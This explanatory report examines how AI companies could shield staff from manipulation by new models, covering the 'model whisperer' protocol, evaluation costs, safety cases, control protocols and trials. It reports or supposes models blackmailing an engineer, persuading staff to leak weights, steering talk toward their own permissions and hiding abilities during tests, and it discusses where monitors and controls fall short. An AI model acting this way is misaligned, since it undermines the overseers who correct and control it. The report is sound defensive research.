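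Some of Anthropic's published tests come closer to the situation of staff. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer at the company that was using it. Dassanayake and colleagues call this kind of test a "honeypot", a staged situation in which a model has both a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. Because the employee in the story is invented, a company can run the test before any real employee talks to the model, but the test shows only whether the model will try to manipulate someone, not whether a real engineer would give in.

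The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that companies signing its safety chapter must assess. The definition covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of "high-stakes decision-makers". An executive who decides whether to release a model arguably fits the second group, though the drafters were probably thinking of politicians. The code also calls for companies to guard against insider threats, which gives staff some indirect protection.

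In July 2023, seven AI companies made early voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to invest in safeguards against insider threats. Those safeguards were meant to protect unreleased model weights, so they protect staff from manipulation only indirectly. A more direct rule might allow only named evaluators to talk to a new model in its first two weeks. An outside auditor could easily check compliance using the company's access logs.

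Stix and colleagues offer a possible framework for such rules. They want companies to test a model for hidden aims before employees use it, and to give employees access according to what their jobs require. One new body would supervise decisions about internal use, and another would monitor that use day to day. The researchers found that industries handling dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides limit who inside an organisation may have access to them. A company could add its limits on contact to the policy that sets employees' access to models instead of writing a separate one.

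### The "model whisperer" proposal

One of the forum proposals from 2025 is much more specific about staff. Programs and weaker AI systems would test a newly trained model first, so the developer learns something about it before anyone talks to it. After that, only a few "model whisperers" could interact with the model, and they couldn't write code for the company's other systems, change permissions or access the weights.

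The whisperers work in pairs and come from different backgrounds. One reads each of the model's answers and has to approve it before the other sees it. They may send at most about one message every four minutes, and must take an hour's break after each hour of conversation. They start with text alone, and the company later adds images, then sound, then video. The model keeps no memory of them. A weaker model may also rephrase the answers to remove persuasive wording, and rephrase the questions to hide who is asking.

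The personnel rules follow the headings of a US government security catalogue. The company screens candidates' psychological health and rescreens whisperers every few months. Within 24 hours, it removes anyone who tries to get around the limits, gain wider access or bring colleagues into contact with the model. Nobody else may use the model until the checks are finished, and any later change to the model requires new checks.

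Some details would need to change. The proposal calls for a family history of good psychological health, but the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act generally forbids US employers from asking for family medical history. It also includes exit interviews about a whisperer's loyalty to humanity and attitude to AI. Whisperers would learn to give the approved answers if their careers depended on them.

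The proposal depends on three assumptions, which its author states openly.

The author assumes that persuasion is gradual, and that no model can make someone do something terrible with a few words. Breaks and slow messages help only if persuasion takes longer than the time allowed. The experimental evidence for this assumption is mixed. Conversations of about 15 minutes changed people's opinions on public policy, but nobody has shown that a model can quickly talk a trained employee into a serious breach. If the assumption is wrong, the time limits would fail, but the separation of powers would still help, because a whisperer who was won over in the first minute would still have no access to the weights.

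**Persuasion does not spread.** This is the more important assumption, because the separation of powers depends on it. If a persuaded whisperer can persuade an engineer, the engineer's access is within the model's reach after all. Suppose each persuaded person goes on to persuade s others on average. As long as s is below 1, a single case leads to an expected total of

1 / (1 − s)

people. With s at 0.1, that is barely more than one person. With s at 0.5 it is two, and at 0.9 it is ten. If s is 1 or more, the total has no limit except the size of the company.

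The author assumes only that whisperers do not acquire the model's powers of persuasion. They could still argue the model's case as any colleague might, and the author allows an exception when a model tells someone something they feel compelled to share. Google's executives rejected Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient, which suggests a low s in that case, but they had no particular reason to want the claim to be true. Executives may be much easier to convince when a whisperer reports that a new model is safe to release.

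The proposal assumes that manipulation is hard to detect. Its author gave this assumption only a 45% chance of being right and noted that many more safeguards would become possible if it were wrong. The warden experiments suggest that a second model can detect a good deal of manipulation, though it also raises false alarms. A company could therefore add a warden to the proposal and have the approving partner see its warnings first.

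### Two weeks with 20 evaluators

The following example shows what such a protocol would involve. Suppose a company has 20 evaluators, in ten pairs, and ten working days. It adopts the proposal's limit of one message every four minutes, or 15 replies an hour, and gives each pair two one-hour sessions a day. The wages and rates below are invented but realistic enough to show which items matter.

| Days | What happens | Hours of conversation |
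|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Programs question the model and report scores. Evaluators write down their views of it and what permissions it should have. | 0 |
| 3–6 | All ten pairs talk to the model, with replies capped at 50 words. | 80 |
| 7–9 | Three pairs get full-length replies of about 300 words. Seven continue with short ones. | 60 |
| 10 | Evaluators write separate verdicts, and an outside interviewer talks to each of them. | 0 |

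The ten pairs talk with the model for a total of 140 hours and receive 2,100 replies. Both members of a pair read everything, so the total exposure is 280 person-hours. Each person's share is 14 hours, which is under a fifth of their working time. They need the rest for breaks, writing up what they saw and checking the model's claims against other sources.

Most evaluators read about 10,500 words from the model. The six who get full-length replies read about 33,000, so they need the most careful follow-up.

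At £1,000 a day for each person, the direct cost is as follows.

| Item | Days of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 evaluators for ten days | 200 | £200,000 |
| Interviews, three hours for each evaluator | 8 | £8,000 |
| One coordinator who never talks to the model | 10 | £10,000 |
| Two decision-makers reading the reports | 2 | £2,000 |
| Total | 220 | £220,000 |

Delay would probably cost more than wages. If 3,000 engineers wait two weeks for a model that would save each of them an hour a week, the company loses 6,000 hours of work, worth about £800,000. The whole plan then costs about £1 million for each new model. If the new model would save each engineer five hours a week, the delay alone would cost £4 million, and managers would be tempted to shorten the plan.

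In the earlier cost-benefit calculation, a rule that covered a few evaluators and cost £1 million paid for itself if the yearly chance of serious harm was above 1 in 500. A company that trained four such models a year would pay that cost four times, so the chance would need to be about 1 in 120. The rule is easier to justify if the company would have done much of the testing anyway.

This spending gives the company a fair chance of seeing moderately rare behaviour. If the model writes something manipulative in one reply out of 1,000, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 2,100 replies is manipulative. If evaluators recognise only half of the manipulative replies they read, the chance that they catch at least one falls to 65%. The company also learns whether the model behaves differently when it can write at length.

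If three pairs of evaluators who haven't compared notes all report that the model keeps steering conversations towards its own permissions, the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one conversation. The interviewer can then use the views the evaluators wrote down on the first day to check whether their own opinions about permissions moved in the same direction.

Evaluators following the plan will usually miss much rarer behaviour. If the model writes something manipulative in one reply out of 10,000, they have a 19% chance of receiving even one example. Once 3,000 engineers are each receiving 100 replies a day, about 30 such replies will appear on the first day. The company therefore needs a reporting line and some monitoring when it opens access, even if evaluators found nothing during the two weeks.

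The plan is also too short to show effects that develop over months. Attachment in the British trial was still changing in the fourth week, but these evaluators talk to the model for only seven days. They don't see it in a three-hour conversation late at night, or during a real project where it has already been useful 200 times. To look for slower effects, the company could keep two pairs working with the model under the same limits after the others finish.

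### Where the measures conflict

Pairing evaluators provides a witness but doubles the hours of exposure. Suppose each hour carries a 0.1% risk that the model wins a person over. The chance that it wins over at least one evaluator during the 140 hours is 13% with ten evaluators working alone and 24% with ten pairs. The chance that it wins over both members of any pair is only about 1 in 500 if the two are affected independently, but the real figure is probably higher because they read the same words at the same time. Pairing is still worthwhile if a pair's report counts only when both members sign it.

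Rotation has a similar drawback. If one person in fifty is vulnerable to this kind of model from the first conversation, a group of 20 has a 33% chance of including at least one such person. Bringing in 20 new people for the next model raises that chance to 55% across all 40. Keeping the same 20 avoids this but lets familiarity build up. Replacing a few people at a time is a compromise, but nobody yet has the data to say how many to replace.

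The whisperer proposal makes rotation even harder, because it forbids whisperers from ever moving to another job in the company. The ban is meant to keep people the AI may have influenced from accessing the model weights or helping decide the company's direction. But a company that replaced all 20 whisperers every year would have 100 people barred from its other jobs after five years, and few good candidates would accept those terms. Whisperers would also have a strong reason to hide any change in themselves, as nuclear weapons staff did when they feared losing certification. A time limit on the ban, combined with an interview before any move to a sensitive post, would keep much of the benefit.

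Screening can make evaluators safer but also less useful. The proposal calls for calm people with good psychological health, who may never experience what a lonely or anxious customer would experience with the same model. The company should accept that this team is testing for danger to the company, and study effects on the public separately, in trials with proper medical advice, rather than hire vulnerable evaluators.

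Rephrasing the model's answers removes some of what evaluators are meant to notice, such as flattery or odd word choices. In the pair arrangement, the partner who approves each answer could still read the original, while the partner who holds the conversation reads the rephrased version. If they judge the model differently, the wording is probably part of the reason.

The hardest rule to keep is that any change to the model requires new checks. Developers adjust a model many times during training, and a company that updated its model weekly could never finish a two-week check before the next update. Google DeepMind faces a similar problem and repeats its full assessment only when a later version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier judgement of the risk. A company could do the same with these checks, and ask a fixed set of questions after smaller updates.

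A trigger based only on changes in ability would miss a model that became more inclined to mislead people without becoming more capable. The trigger should therefore also include changes in behaviour, such as a model suddenly giving different answers to the fixed questions.

### Building the case that a protocol works

Dassanayake and colleagues describe how a company could set out its evidence in a "safety case", a structured argument that a particular use of a model is acceptably safe. The company starts with a precise claim, for example that the model will not get its own weights out of the company. It then lists the ways the claim could fail and addresses each with a separate argument. The researchers want manipulation of employees to have its own argument, alongside the one for hacking.

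Under that branch, the company uses one or more of the arguments described earlier, which rest on the model's inability, on controls or on the model's trustworthiness. An argument from inability can use direct tests of manipulation or evidence that the model lacks a skill it would need, such as planning over a long period, understanding its own situation or working out what people think. The researchers consider this indirect evidence weaker, because the company may have overlooked a kind of manipulation that doesn't need the missing skill. A model might also hide its abilities during tests, so they recommend testing it in many settings and looking for unexplained jumps in performance.

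Limits on contact belong to the argument from control. Dassanayake and colleagues divide controls into three kinds, which detect manipulation, disrupt it, or strengthen people and systems against it. The whisperer proposal relies mostly on the second and third kinds, through slow messages and separated powers. It lacks a measure the researchers call "inquiry", in which a second AI system questions the model to see whether it can support its claims. Inquiry could catch some false statements that rephrasing an answer would leave in place.

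To show that its controls work, a company could follow a proposed procedure adapted from other research on AI control. It would write down the protocol, build an imitation of the workplace, and train a substitute model to attempt manipulation. It would then run that model against people or AI systems standing in for employees, and work out what the results imply for real use.

For that last step, the people in the test must be at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible employee, and the substitute must be at least as good at manipulation as the real model. Otherwise the test could make the protocol look safer than it is. A company could meet the first requirement more easily by testing people who have had no training. It could help meet the second by telling the team that builds the substitute exactly which controls the substitute will face.

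### Trials with volunteers

A randomised trial would give some volunteers ordinary access to a model and others access under the protocol. Each volunteer would do several realistic tasks with harmless outcomes, such as reviewing a test report or deciding which folders in a mock company an assistant may open. In some tasks, the researchers would secretly instruct the model to steer the volunteer towards the wrong answer. In the rest, the model would be honest, so that the researchers could also count the good decisions the protocol prevents.

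The number of volunteers needed depends on how common the bad decisions are. The table shows roughly how many volunteers each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance, if each volunteer contributes one decision.

| Bad decisions with ordinary access | Bad decisions under the protocol | Volunteers in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 120 |
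| 30% | 20% | 290 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |

Companies could recruit several hundred people for a trial, but hardly any could recruit 9,400 trained professionals. Trials can therefore test whether a protocol reduces everyday errors of judgement, but not whether it prevents the rare betrayal that would do the most harm. To prevent that betrayal, a company has to rely on separated powers and two-person approval, whose effect it can work out without knowing how persuasive the model is.

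The whole protocol might work because of one measure, while the others only add to the burden. To find out, the researchers could test two measures at once in four groups: one with delayed replies, one with a second reader, one with both and one with neither. Every volunteer contributes to the estimate for each measure, so the trial needs few extra volunteers unless the researchers also want to know whether one measure changes the effect of the other.

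King reports that Google DeepMind has released all the materials needed to repeat its manipulation studies with human participants, so a company could start from those materials. The company should keep the debriefing at the end of the studies, but it would have to replace the questions about investments and supplements with tasks like the ones its own staff do.

To consent, volunteers should know beforehand that an AI may try to mislead them, but the warning may make them more careful and so make the model look less dangerous than it is. No trial design fully removes this problem. The researchers could tell volunteers that the trial will last several weeks and include some misleading advice, without revealing which tasks contain it. Volunteers will probably become less careful as they get used to the work, as people do in an office.

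Employees asked to volunteer may feel unable to refuse, or worry that a manager will learn how easily they gave in. An outside team should run the trial and give the company only group results. Volunteers should be free to leave without explanation, and the debriefing should correct each false claim they heard, since people who have just been deceived by an AI seem to respond well to such corrections.

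Some forms of manipulation are too harmful to try on people. Dassanayake and colleagues write that tests of blackmail, bribery and coercion would probably have to use AI systems in place of human targets. King writes that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically when deeply held personal beliefs are at stake. An evaluator's belief about whether a model deserves moral consideration would be one such belief, and it is also among those a company most needs to understand.

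### AI systems in place of people

Using AI systems as stand-ins for staff avoids these ethical problems and allows thousands of conversations to be run cheaply. The whisperer proposal suggests training a stronger model to steer a weaker one towards chosen outcomes, then measuring which safeguards make this harder. Its main weakness, which the proposal itself gives a 65% chance, is that the stronger model would learn to exploit oddities of the weaker one that have no equivalent in people. A safeguard that blocked this exploitation would score well but might not protect an engineer at all.

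Stand-ins also don't get tired, fall out with a colleague or grow fond of a model over a month, so they can't be used to test most of the reasons for breaks and rotation. In the warden experiments, the stand-ins followed advice more readily than people did. They are better suited to comparing versions of a program, such as two ways of wording a warning, than to predicting how many employees a protocol would protect.

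A company could check how far to trust simulated stand-ins by running the same small comparison on them and on people. If five versions of a warden finish in nearly the same order with 300 people as with the stand-ins, the company can use stand-ins to sort through the next fifty versions and test only the best few on people. If the order differs, the company has paid for one trial and learned to stop relying on the simulation.

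Both methods have a limit that more money won't remove. They test a protocol against a substitute that people built or instructed, and Dassanayake and colleagues expect that once models match human experts at manipulation, it will be hard to claim that the substitute is as capable as the real model. Models have already outperformed the best people researchers could recruit on some persuasion tasks. A good result therefore applies only to models about as persuasive as the one in the trial, and the company has to repeat the trial when a clearly more persuasive model arrives.
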